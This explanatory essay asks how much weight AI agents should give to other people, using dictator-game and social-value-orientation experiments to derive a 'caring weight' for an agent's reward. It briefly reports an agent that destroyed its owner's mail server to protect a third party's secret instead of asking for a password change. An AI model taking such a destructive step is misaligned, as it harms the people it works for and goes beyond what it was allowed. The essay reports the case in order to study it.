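# Measured human altruism as a reference point for how much AI agents should care about others

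## The weight an artificial agent gives to other people

An artificial agent is a computer program that chooses actions to reach a goal, and the easiest way to reach a goal sometimes leaves someone else worse off. The agent's designer has to decide how much weight the agent should give to that loss. Economists and psychologists have long measured how much money people give up, and how much pain or effort they accept, for the sake of strangers. Their results are one possible basis for choosing the weight.

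*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the problem. Three agents want to cross a simulated grid from an entrance to an exit, and each loses a point for every step. One of them keeps a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. An agent that counts only its own steps walks through the garden. It does so because the total it is built to maximize leaves out the gardener's 20 points, not because anything in its design is hostile to the gardener.

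That total is the agent's reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, the designer writes a rule that turns each action and its result into a number, and the agent gradually learns the way of acting that collects the most over time. That number has to reflect everything the designer wants. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a reward has to discourage unwanted outcomes as well as specify the task. The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know which ones are right, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020).

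A side effect is a change in the world that the goal allows but does not call for, such as trampled flowers. Some earlier methods for avoiding side effects were based on how far an agent's actions reduced its own future options. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the garden paper, instead counts side effects as negative when they impede the future wellbeing or agency of others. The two approaches can give different results. For example, a cook without allergies, planning only for its own next meal, has no reason to disinfect the kitchen after handling peanuts, even if someone else who uses it is allergic.

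### Bystanders and principals

The gardener is a bystander, a person who is affected by an agent's action but neither gave the agent its task nor agreed to the effect. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

Ordinary uses of AI agents can affect bystanders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which deals with tracing agents back to the people who run them, gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent. Though its operator means no harm, the agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and degrades it for other users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a purchasing agent's order affects the vendor's books, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the product matters for safety, the risk to workers. None of these parties took part in the delegation that authorised the order. Economists call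 such harms externalities, and their usual remedies are regulation beforehand and liability afterwards. These remedies act on the agent from outside, whereas a weight on bystanders' welfare would be part of how it chooses.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, mostly protects the principal, the person being acted for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train an AI agent to be loyal to its principal except where its actions would break the law. Such an agent could still make strangers worse off in many legal ways. *AI loyalty* (2020) recounts a similar objection from Russell, that a loyal assistant might obey the law but still violate social norms to serve its user.

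An agent that takes a bystander into account can still respond badly when that person's wishes conflict with its owner's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent caught between obeying its owner and keeping someone else's secret. It destroyed its own mail server, which its owner also needed, although it could have asked the other person to change a password. The paper leaves open the question of who defines the values such an agent applies.

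### A reward that counts other people

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build concern for others directly into the reward. For the case in which everyone acts at the same time, their formula is, in simplified form,

$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_{i} \alpha_i r_i$$

where $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, $r_i$ is the reward of each other person $i$, and the $\alpha$s are numbers that the designer picks. The paper's name for them is caring coefficients. Since the agent may not know what the others want, the full version replaces $r_i$ with an average over several guesses about person $i$'s reward, each counted according to its probability.

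With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and every other coefficient at zero, the formula reduces to the original, self-regarding reward. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ the agent ignores its own costs altogether. Only the proportions matter, though: doubling every coefficient doubles every total and leaves the ranking of actions as it was. One number is therefore enough to describe the agent's attitude to person $i$:

$$w = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1}$$

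The caring weight $w$ is how much one unit of another person's welfare counts relative to one unit of the agent's own payoff. At $w = 0$ the agent is indifferent to the other person, and at $w = 1$ it treats that person's losses like its own. Values above 1 put the other person first. A negative value would make the agent give up some of its own payoff to harm the other person, a misuse that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn about.

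The weight determines how much an agent will give up to spare someone else a loss. Suppose, ignoring the third walker, that going round the garden takes four extra steps (a figure chosen for illustration), so the agent loses 4 points. If it crosses instead, the gardener loses 20 points, which the agent counts as $20w$. It goes round if $20w > 4$, so when $w$ is above 0.2. An agent with $w = 0.1$ would trample this garden but would take the detour for a gardener who stood to lose 50 points. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which uses a weight between 0 and 1 in the same role, makes the general point that an agent will act for a large collective gain at very little loss to itself unless its weight is very close to 0. The exact value therefore matters most when the two sides have similar amounts at stake, and least when a trivial effort would spare someone a disaster.

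When an agent works on somebody's behalf, its "own reward" represents the principal's task, so the four extra steps use the principal's time. A person who gives money to a stranger in an experiment gives their own. This difference matters whenever a weight measured in people is used in an artificial agent.

How an agent treats others depends on the form of the formula as well as on $w$. In the formula above, a benefit to the gardener counts as much as an equal loss, so the agent has a reason to help as well as to avoid harm. Designers who only want the agent to avoid harm can use another version from the same paper, which lowers the agent's reward when others end up worse off than at the start but does not raise it when they end up better off. A third version counts only whoever would be worst off.

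The paper does not establish what $w$ should be. According to the paper, different agents may gain rewards at very different scales, and a designer might correct for this through the caring coefficients, but "in general it may be difficult to determine appropriate values for ...". The peer-reviewed version by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues repeats this caveat.

A coefficient has to convert units as well as express concern. If the agent's reward runs from 0 to 10 and the gardener's from 0 to 1,000, a coefficient of 1 on each does not express equal concern. Somebody also has to decide what a person's "reward" consists of. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses one answer, a person's wellbeing, without assuming that wellbeing is just getting what one prefers. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, but researchers can collect data on what people believe contributes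 to it, and the paper considers the disagreement about its nature relatively narrow. Even if all of this were settled, somebody would still have to decide how much concern the agent should have.

Two developers of large language models, which many current agents run on, have described how their models should treat others, but a reader cannot derive a value of $w$ from either description. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated to 21 January 2026 in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* by Mor, Abend and colleagues, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It tells the model to give weight to its principals' instructions and to the interests of third parties, whom it treats as a separate group. For possible harms, it lists considerations such as probability, severity, the number of people affected, and their consent and vulnerability,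 then asks the model to use its judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects models that act as agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

We can still learn something about the weight a model gives to others from its behavior. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had Claude monitor conversations between other AI agents and found that it intervened in hostile exchanges less often as intervening required a greater sacrifice. The potential victims were AI systems, not people, and Claude's concern also changed with how the recipient was labeled and how its own role was framed, so the result doesn't establish a single stable weight. But varying the sacrifice required to help, and observing when the model stops helping, is a sound method in principle.

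### Human choices as a source for the number

Researchers can apply the same method to people, and psychologists already describe the outcome with a formula of the same shape. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives it as

$$U(p_s, p_o) = w_s p_s + w_o p_o$$

where $p_s$ is a person's own material payoff, $p_o$ is the other's, and $w_s$ and $w_o$ are the weights that the person places on each. Dividing $w_o$ by $w_s$ gives the caring weight. A figure estimated from human choices thus has the right form to go into an agent's reward without any translation.

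Some engineers have drawn on this work. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the psychologists' measure and data on how it varies among humans to model whether a driver or an automated car will open a gap for a merging vehicle. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) presents a scheme for sharing rewards among learning agents, based on empirical models of human altruism and fairness.

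Experiments with money also avoid part of the problem of units. When a participant divides ten dollars with a stranger, both payoffs are in dollars, and the experimenter fixes how many dollars the stranger gains for each one the participant gives up. Part of the problem remains, because a dollar may do more for a poor recipient than for a rich giver. The choice also costs the participant money, unlike stating an opinion. A figure obtained this way may or may not be right for an artificial agent.

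Such experiments are usually said to measure altruism, but researchers disagree on what the word means. *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites an analysis by Pfattheicher and colleagues in which more than 74% of the articles on prosocial behaviour or altruism contained no relevant definition. It also quotes the psychologist Daniel Batson, who defines altruism as "motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare". By that standard, someone who gives only to look generous is not altruistic, however large the gift. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of brain and body measurements, describes altruism more broadly, as actions that people undertake to benefit others, often at some cost to themselves.

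The caring weight measures altruism by what people give up for others, regardless of motive. Two people who each give a stranger three of their ten dollars, one out of sympathy and the other to avoid feeling guilty, receive the same $w$. Even psychological egoism, the view that people always help others ultimately for their own benefit, could be true without changing any measured weight, because it concerns only people's reasons for giving. The measure suits artificial agents because the coefficients in an agent's reward also determine only what the agent will give up, and for whom. Motives can still affect the measured weight if they make behaviour depend on circumstances. A person who gives in order to be seen giving would presumably give less in private, so a public and a private experiment would yield different weights.

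### Match, exceed or follow

Both what people do and what they say are evidence of how much they care about others. The revealed norm is the level of concern people show in real choices when helping others means giving something up. The stated norm is the level of concern people say they would or should show. Someone who keeps eight of ten dollars but tells an interviewer that an even split is the decent thing gives evidence of both. Stated norms include both predictions ("I would share") and moral judgements ("one should share"), and many people hold the moral judgement while expecting to fall short of it.

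One proposal is that artificial agents should match what people do, which means setting $w$ at the revealed norm. This could be the norm of a whole population or of the individual user. *AI loyalty* favours the individual version, in which a sophisticated assistant would learn from its user's decisions how much weight to give to the interests of others, within some hard ethical limits. Such an assistant would presumably be only as considerate as its user.

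Another proposal is that AI agents should give others more weight than humans do. The obvious benchmark is $w = 1$. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes utilitarian welfare functions, which add up the utilities of all members of society with equal weight, as one way to define what an AI system should aim at, and warns that imposing a bad welfare function harms society even with the best intentions. If the human figure is below 1, any value between the two would also exceed it, so this proposal needs the human measurement as a floor and an argument for how far above it to go. Honesty offers a partial precedent, since Anthropic wants Claude's standards of honesty to be substantially higher than those in many standard visions of human ethics, ruling out even white lies.

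The remaining proposal is to set $w$ at the norm people state. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) is an early example of training models on judgements that researchers asked people for. For one task, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant a typical person from the United States would find them. Using a dataset of about 23,000 pairs, a model learned a utility function meant to reproduce the ranking. These rankings inform $r_i$, the term in the formula for what is good or bad for a person. To find a stated norm for $w$, researchers need to ask instead how much one person should give up for another.

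These proposals conflict only to the extent that the measured values of $w$ differ from 1. If people's choices and statements both implied $w = 1$, then matching people's conduct, following their stated norms and giving everyone equal weight would all produce the same agent.

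## The dictator game

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who cannot refuse or respond. Economists have published more than a hundred studies that use it, and researchers have since put language models in the dictator's role.

In a typical session, the experimenter sends volunteers to two rooms and pairs each person in one room with someone in the other, without telling either who their partner is. The person in the first room, the dictator, receives some money, say $10, and decides how much to pass to their partner, the recipient. The experimenter pays them both accordingly, and the game ends.

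A player who cares only about money passes nothing, because the recipient can't reward or punish the choice and strangers who never meet have no reputation to protect with each other. In the older ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to offer something.

When Forsythe and colleagues removed the veto in 1994, offers fell to about 20% on average, and about a third of dictators gave nothing, according to *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of such experiments by Engelmann and Strobel (2007). In an earlier version from 1986, students could only split $20 evenly or keep $18, and 76% chose the even split. Engelmann and Strobel suspect that this figure was so high because the only alternative was so lopsided.

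Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled about 130 papers covering more than 41,000 individual decisions. On average, dictators gave away 28% of the money. Amounts varied widely, with 36% of dictators giving nothing, 17% splitting the money equally, 5% giving all of it away and the remaining 42% or so choosing some other amount.

Engel also estimated how each feature of an experiment affected giving while holding the others constant. Being a student lowered the gift by about 10 percentage points, and being elderly raised it by about 34. The participants are usually students, so the 28% average probably understates what a cross-section of adults would give.

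### From a share to a weight

It is tempting to read the 28% as a caring weight of 0.28, but the two are different quantities. Take a linear chooser, who maximises their own payoff plus $w$ times the other person's. If this person has $m$ dollars and gives $g$ of them, the total is

$$(m - g) + wg = m - (1 - w)g$$

A linear chooser gives nothing when $w$ is below 1, because every dollar given lowers the total, and gives everything when $w$ is above 1. When $w$ is exactly 1, all divisions are equally good. A linear chooser with $w = 0.9$ therefore behaves like one with $w = 0$, and the 36% of dictators who gave nothing could have any weight below 1. The dictators who gave a quarter or a third fit the formula only if they all have a weight of exactly 1.

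Intermediate gifts make more sense if money has diminishing returns, so that a person's tenth dollar matters less than the first. A common way to represent this is with logarithms. The dictator then maximises

$$\ln(m - g) + w\ln(g)$$

The best gift is the one at which another dollar would add as much on the recipient's side as it would take away on the dictator's, which means $w/g = 1/(m - g)$. Writing $s$ for the share given, $g/m$, and rearranging, we get

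$$s = \frac{w}{1 + w} \qquad \text{or} \qquad w = \frac{s}{1 - s}$$

An equal split now corresponds to $w = 1$, and giving nothing corresponds to $w = 0$. Engel's average gift of 28% corresponds to a weight of about 0.4.

That number is fragile. For one thing, the order of averaging matters. Suppose one dictator gives nothing and another gives half. Their average gift is 25%, which converts to a weight of 0.33, but their individual weights are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. For the 5% who give everything, no finite weight fits, so a population average of individual weights does not even exist. (A median does.)

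The calculation also assumes that neither person has any money besides the experimenter's ten dollars. If both people instead have $1,000 in savings and the logarithms apply to their total wealth, ten dollars barely changes how much the next dollar matters to either of them. The dictator is then close to a linear chooser, and a gift of 28% implies a weight of about 0.996. It seems unlikely that students value strangers almost exactly as much as themselves. People probably think about the money in the experiment separately from the rest of their wealth, but the figure of 0.4 depends on that assumption.

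Putting this weight directly into an artificial agent may not reproduce the giving it was estimated from. The reward formula with caring coefficients is linear in everyone's rewards, so if those rewards are measured in dollars, an agent with $w = 0.4$ would give nothing in the dictator game, even though the weight came from people who gave 28%.

### Varying the price of giving

A single gift cannot show both how much a dictator cares and how quickly returns diminish, because many combinations of the two lead to the same gift. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, separated them by varying the price of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens that could be worth more to one person than to the other. A typical question offered 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if the student kept it and 2 points if the student gave it away, with each point worth ten cents.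 Each student answered eight such questions, or eleven in the last session, and the experimenters then paid out one picked at random.

The price of giving is the number of points the dictator loses for each point the recipient gains. The table shows the average choices at different prices. The last column applies the logarithmic conversion to those averages.

| Tokens | Points if kept / passed | Price of giving | Average tokens passed | Share passed | Implied $w$ (logarithmic) |
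|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 / 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 40 | 3 / 1 | 3 | 8.0 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 60 | 2 / 1 | 2 | 12.7 | 21% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 23.0 | 23% | 0.30 |
| 60 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 | 19.4 | 32% | 0.48 |
| 40 | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | 12.8 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 40 | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 14.8 | 37% | 0.59 |

A dictator with logarithmic utility would pass the same share of tokens at every price, because tripling the value of a passed token adds a constant, $w \ln 3$, to the total and doesn't affect the best choice. The implied weight in the last column would then be the same in every row, but it rises from 0.25 to 0.47 as the price falls from 3 to a third. The range is wider if we include the first and last rows, which come from only the 34 students in the last session. On average, people respond to price more than the logarithmic formula allows.

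The averages also mix people who want different things. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to the student if kept and 3 points to the recipient if passed. A selfish student keeps all of them. A student who wants equal payoffs passes 10, which leaves both people with 30 points. A student who wants the largest total passes all 40, which gives the recipient 120 points. If the values are reversed, so that a kept token is worth 3 points and a passed token 1, the student who wants equality passes 30 tokens and the one who wants the largest total passes none. Their motives are easy to tell apart because, when passed tokens become more valuable relative to kept ones, the student who wants equality passes fewer and the one who wants the largest total passes more. In the ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one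 split over another.

Andreoni and Miller found that 22.7% of the students were perfectly selfish, 14.2% always equalised payoffs and 6.2% always gave the tokens to whoever could get more points from them. After they assigned everyone else to the closest of these patterns, the selfish group made up 47.2% of the students, the equalising group 30.4% and the group that maximised the total payoff 22.4%.

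Under the linear formula, some of these choices put limits on $w$ with no further assumption about diminishing returns. A linear chooser gives everything when $w$ is above the price and nothing when it is below. The 40 perfectly selfish students gave nothing even at a price of a third, so their weight is below 0.33. The 11 students who maximised the total gave everything at a price of a half and nothing at a price of 2, so their weight is between 0.5 and 2. Six of the 11 kept all the tokens at a price of 1, so the weight of those six is no higher than 1.

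For the remaining students, Andreoni and Miller estimated a more flexible formula,

$$U = \left(a\,\pi_s^{\rho} + (1 - a)\,\pi_o^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\pi_s$ is the dictator's payoff, $\pi_o$ is the recipient's, $a$ measures selfishness and $\rho$ measures how readily the dictator trades one payoff for the other. With $\rho = 1$ this is the linear chooser. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes the logarithmic formula, and at very negative values only the smaller of the two payoffs counts. The caring weight is $(1 - a)/a$, the value of a unit for the recipient when both people have the same amount. From the published estimates, this comes to 0.32 for the nearly selfish students, 0.53 for those who leaned towards equality and 0.74 for those who leaned towards the largest total.

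The conversion from the share given in an ordinary dictator game now becomes

$$w = \left(\frac{s}{1 - s}\right)^{1 - \rho}$$

The estimates for the students who leaned towards the largest total imply that they would give about 28% in the ordinary game, the same as Engel's average. Their $\rho$ is 0.67, so this gift corresponds to a weight of 0.74, whereas it would correspond to 0.4 if $\rho$ were 0. With the $\rho$ of −0.35 estimated for the students who leaned towards equality, the same gift would imply a weight of 0.29, less than half as large as 0.74.

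The acronym in the paper's title stands for the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test of whether a person's choices contradict each other. A student fails if, for example, they choose division A over division B, then later choose B when an even better version of A is available. Only 3 of the 176 students had serious violations. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people answering the eight questions at random, 78% of the simulated people failed. Most students' generosity therefore followed a stable rule, at least within one session, although the rule varied a lot between students.

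### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion, published in 1999, explains giving by a dislike of unequal outcomes. For two people, the formula is

$$U = \pi_s - \alpha\max(\pi_o - \pi_s, 0) - \beta\max(\pi_s - \pi_o, 0)$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much a person minds having less than the other player, and $\beta$ measures how much they mind having more. A dictator who starts with all the money has more. Giving away a dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, which is worth $2\beta$ to them. The dictator therefore gives nothing if $\beta$ is below a half and splits the money equally if $\beta$ is above a half.

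We can rewrite this theory in terms of a caring weight. While the dictator is ahead, the formula reduces to $(1 - \beta)\pi_s + \beta\pi_o$, so

$$w = \frac{\beta}{1 - \beta}$$

and the threshold $\beta = 1/2$ is the familiar $w = 1$. Once the dictator falls behind, the weight becomes $-\alpha/(1 + \alpha)$, which is negative whenever $\alpha$ is positive. An inequity-averse person helps those who have less and would, if it were cheap enough, harm those who have more.

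The theory explains the cluster of equal splits, which the linear chooser model does not, but it explains other gifts poorly. Engelmann and Strobel point out that the many dictators who give an intermediate amount fit the formula only if their $\beta$ is exactly a half. The theory also can't explain the 5% of dictators in Engel's data who gave everything, since they ended up with less than the recipient.

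Experiments in which the recipient gains more than the dictator gives up are even stronger evidence against the theory. In one, by Cox, both people started with $10 and the experimenter tripled whatever the dictator sent. Anyone who sent money ended up poorer than the recipient, yet 63% sent some. In another, by Kritikos and Bolle, 58% of participants preferred 10 German marks for themselves and 40 for the other person to 20 for themselves and 10 for the other. They gave up 10 marks so that somebody else could gain 30, so if they valued money linearly, they gave the other person's money at least a third of the weight they gave their own.

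Some people do act on a dislike of having less than others, though. In the last session of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the 34 students also faced divisions that they could not change, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person. They could only choose how much each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. Eight of them lowered the value on at least one question, mostly when the other person had more. The students who did this with the 10–130 division chose five cents on average, giving up 50 cents to reduce a stranger's payment by $6.50.

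The theory matters for designers because people can choose equal splits for different reasons. Engelmann and Strobel note that the choices of Andreoni and Miller's equality group fit both inequity aversion and a special concern for whoever has least. An agent built on inequity aversion could gain by making a better-off bystander poorer, while one built on concern for whoever has least never would.

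Blanco, Engelmann and Normann measured how far people differ by having 72 participants choose repeatedly between £20 for themselves with nothing for the recipient and £$x$ for each, with $x$ running from 0 to 20. A linear chooser who switches to the equal option at £15 has a weight of $20/15 - 1$, or 0.33. Sixty-one participants answered consistently, but their switching points covered the entire range, so a single weight describes them poorly. Two chose the equal option even at £0 each, while five chose it only at £20 each, when it cost them nothing.

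### How the design changes the gift

Small changes to the rules of the dictator game can make most of the giving disappear. That shouldn't happen if people bring their concern for others to the experiment, as all of these formulas imply.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied the choices dictators had. Everyone began with $5, and each dictator had another $5 to share. In the ordinary version, dictators could give the recipient any part of the extra $5. In a second version they could also take up to $1 from the recipient, and in a third up to $5. In the fourth they could also take up to $5, but both people had first earned their money (the dictator $10 and the recipient $5) by sorting mail for half an hour. The weights in the table assume logarithmic utility over all the money the two people held in the experiment.

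| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to recipient | Implied $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | 0.73 |
| Can take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | 0.55 |
| Can take $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | 0.20 |
| Can take $5, after earning | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | 0.36 |

The average fell partly because some dictators who gave nothing in the ordinary version would presumably have taken money if they could, and the later versions let them. But this cannot explain why the share of givers fell from 71% to 10%, because someone who would rather give a dollar than keep everything can still give that dollar when the rules also permit taking.

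List's explanation is that people judge what counts as decent behaviour by the options they have. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but it looks restrained when they can also take. Some dictators in the third version took less than the full $5, so they were not simply selfish, and when both sides had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took. People seem to have been avoiding the worst available option more than weighing a stranger's money against their own.

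Bardsley reached a similar result in 2008 by comparing a game in which dictators could only give with one in which they could only take. According to Engelmann and Strobel, about 45% made the most selfish choice in both games. The inconsistency came mainly from people who chose an amount in between, whose gifts a logarithmic formula is supposed to explain.

Engel's meta-analysis found that the option to take had no significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this result to how Engel had coded the relevant studies. They found a significant negative effect, while most of his other results held up. The size of the effect across studies remains uncertain. Researchers who later corrected 286 standard errors and ten averages in Engel's data estimated a drop of about 6 percentage points, but the margin of error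 included zero. List's direct experimental comparison is stronger evidence that the option matters, although its participants were students at one university.

#### Who is watching, and who receives

In a double-blind experiment, even the experimenter cannot tell which dictator made which choice. Engelmann and Strobel report that this procedure cuts giving by about half. Two well-known double-blind studies that Andreoni and Miller cite found average gifts of 9.2% and 15%, which correspond to weights of 0.10 and 0.18 under the logarithmic formula. But in the corrected version of Engel's data, double-blind procedures have almost no effect once other features of the experiments are held constant. A regression across studies can easily miss an effect, because studies that use the procedure may differ from others in many ways, but double-blind procedures clearly do not always halve giving.

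Anonymous giving may also be a poor measure of altruism. Some dictators may doubt that the recipient exists, and anonymity would then lower giving for reasons unrelated to their concern for real people. Anonymous giving could also overstate that concern. In *They Come to Play*, Carpenter, Liati and Vickery designed double-blind games to remove the social reasons for giving as far as possible, but participants gave just as much as in the standard double-blind game. Their choices correlated with their answers to a questionnaire on attention deficit and hyperactivity. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that participants give because they come to the laboratory expecting to do something, and passing money is the only thing they can do.

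Dictators give more when the recipient is less anonymous. In an experiment by Charness and Gneezy, telling dictators the recipient's family name raised the average gift from 18% to 27%. When Bohnet and Frey let dictators see who their recipients were and hear the recipients say something about themselves, the average rose to 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half. The logarithmic formula would give a weight slightly above 1 for that experiment.

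Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren found the most extreme result in the other direction when they had dictators earn the money in a quiz and used a double-blind procedure. Between 92% and 97% of the dictators gave nothing, depending on how much they had earned, and nobody gave more than a fifth of the money.

#### Paying to avoid the choice

Dana, Cain and Dawes gave dictators the option to take $9 and leave instead of dividing $10. If a dictator left, the recipient would never learn that there had been anything to share. About a third of the dictators took the $9.

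No caring weight can account for the choice to leave. A person with $w = 0$ or a negative weight should stay and keep all $10. A person with any positive weight should stay, keep $9 and give the recipient $1, which costs no more than leaving and benefits somebody. The dictators who left apparently paid to keep the recipient ignorant, so that they could have the money without disappointing anyone. In an ordinary dictator game, at least some of them would probably have given something, and a researcher would have recorded it as concern for the recipient's payoff.

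#### Who plays which role

Experimenters also assign the roles in different ways, which most comparisons have overlooked. In the standard protocol, half the participants are dictators and the other half only receive. Andreoni and Miller introduced an interactive protocol, in which every participant decides as a dictator and receives whatever another dictator gives them. In a third protocol, role uncertainty, everyone decides before the experimenter draws lots to determine whose decisions count.

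The researchers who corrected Engel's data also checked the instructions in all 131 papers to see which protocol each had used. The interactive protocol lowered giving by about 5 percentage points on average compared with the standard one. Role uncertainty had an effect of about the same size, but the evidence for it was weaker. The interactive protocol also made giving depend more on how much the recipient gained. They estimated that it lowered the gift by 5 or 6 points when a dollar passed was worth a dollar to the recipient, and raised it by about 3 points when it was worth two.

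A dictator who also expects to receive money has to think about what other dictators will do. Engelmann and Strobel observe that even someone who dislikes inequality may keep everything if they expect to get nothing from their own dictator. Andreoni and Miller's figure of 47% selfish students could therefore be too high. Their students may also have responded more strongly to the price of giving than they would have in the standard game, so the rise in the implied weight from 0.25 to 0.47 may be partly due to the protocol.

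## The social value orientation slider

Andreoni and Miller distinguished their students' motives by varying the price of giving. Psychologists do the same with a shorter test of social value orientation (SVO), which is how a person weighs their own outcomes against someone else's. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a set of sliders that expresses SVO as a single angle. Engineers have since built such angles into vehicles and learning agents, and researchers have prompted language models with them.

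The test has six main items. Each is a line of nine options running from one pair of payoffs, for the respondent and a stranger, to another pair, and the respondent marks the option they like best. The stranger has no say, so every item is a dictator game, with a different trade-off between the two people's payoffs.

| Item | Least for the other (self / other) | Most for the other (self / other) | Price of giving |
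|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 | 0 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 85 / 85 | 50 / 100 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 85 / 15 | 50 / 100 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 1 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 0.43 |

In item 1 the respondent gets 85 points wherever they put the mark, so being generous takes nothing away from them. In item 2 being generous also earns the respondent more points, and only someone who cares about being ahead would turn down 100 points to keep the other person at 15. Item 5 is the ordinary dictator game, except that neither person can end up with fewer than 50 points.

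The odd-looking payoffs come from a circle of radius 50 around the point (50, 50), with the respondent's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. An individualist, who cares only about their own payoff, prefers the rightmost point, (100, 50). An altruist, who in this scheme wants the other person to have as much as possible, prefers the top point, (50, 100). The total payoff is largest at about (85, 85), and a competitor gets the largest lead over the other person at about (85, 15). The six items are the six straight lines that connect these four points.

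Murphy and colleagues tried the test on 56 students at a European university. In each session, they chose four students by lottery and paid out one of each student's decisions at half a Swiss franc per point.

### From six choices to an angle

The score is the direction in which a person's average choice lies from the centre of the circle:

$$\text{SVO}^\circ = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_o - 50}{\bar{A}_s - 50}\right)$$

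where $\bar{A}_s$ is the average number of points the respondent keeps over the six items and $\bar{A}_o$ is the average number they give to the other person.

A respondent might choose 85/85 in item 1, 100/50 in item 2, 85/85 in item 3, 68/58 in item 4, 81/69 in item 5 and 89/76 in item 6. They would keep 508 points in total, or 84.7 per item, and give 423, or 70.5 per item. Subtracting 50 from each average leaves 34.7 and 20.5. The ratio of 20.5 to 34.7 is 0.59, and the angle with that tangent is 30.6°.

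Murphy and colleagues set the boundaries between categories halfway between the scores that perfectly consistent people would get. An individualist who always takes the most for themselves scores at most 7.82°, and someone who always chooses the largest total scores at least 37.09°, so the boundary between individualistic and prosocial is 22.45°.

Between 58% and 64% of their students scored as prosocial, depending on the session, and almost all the rest as individualistic. Two much larger samples gave similar results. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) used a random part of a representative Dutch panel, with 415 usable answers in the first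 month.

| Category | Angle | 31 countries and regions | Dutch panel, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | counted as prosocial | 0.5% |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 56% | 67% |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | 42% | 33% |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | 3% | 0.2% |

The slider probably finds too few competitors. The same 8,021 people also took an older test, the Triple Dominance Measure, which offers three answers per question, such as 480 points each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other person, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Of the people it could classify, 13.7% were competitive. Liu and colleagues trace part of the gap to the slider's items. Only items 1 and 2 separate competitors from individualists, because in the other four both types prefer the same end of the line. Someone with a mildly negative caring weight, say −0.2, would leave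 the stranger with 15 points in item 1, where the choice doesn't affect one's own points, but would take 100 points and give the stranger 50 in item 2. That person scores −7.8° and counts as an individualist.

### From the angle to a weight

Researchers who want a number for an economic model usually take the tangent of the angle. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019), in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure*, a manual for software that runs the test, give the formula as

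$$U = \pi_s + w\,\pi_o, \qquad w = \tan(\text{SVO}^\circ)$$

(they write $\alpha$ for the weight). Their example is a respondent with an angle of 22.8°, whose weight comes out as 0.42.

The conversion would be exact if people could choose any point on the circle. A linear chooser would then pick the point that lies from the centre in the direction that raises $U$ fastest. That direction goes $w$ steps up for every step to the right, so the tangent of its angle is $w$.

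But the slider's options lie on straight lines, not on the circle. On a straight line, a linear chooser picks one end or the other, depending on whether $w$ is above or below the number of points they give up for each point the other person gains. In item 4, a person with $w = 0.5$ gives up 35 points so that the other person gains 85, which they value at 42.5. In item 6, they give up 15 points for the other person's 35, which they value at 17.5. They refuse to give up 50 points for 50 in item 5, or 35 for 15 in item 3. A person with $w = 0.9$ makes the same six choices, so both score 37.1°, and taking the tangent gives both a weight of 0.76.

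Going through the items in this way for every possible weight gives only seven scores.

| True weight of a linear chooser | Angle | Tangent |
|---|---|---|
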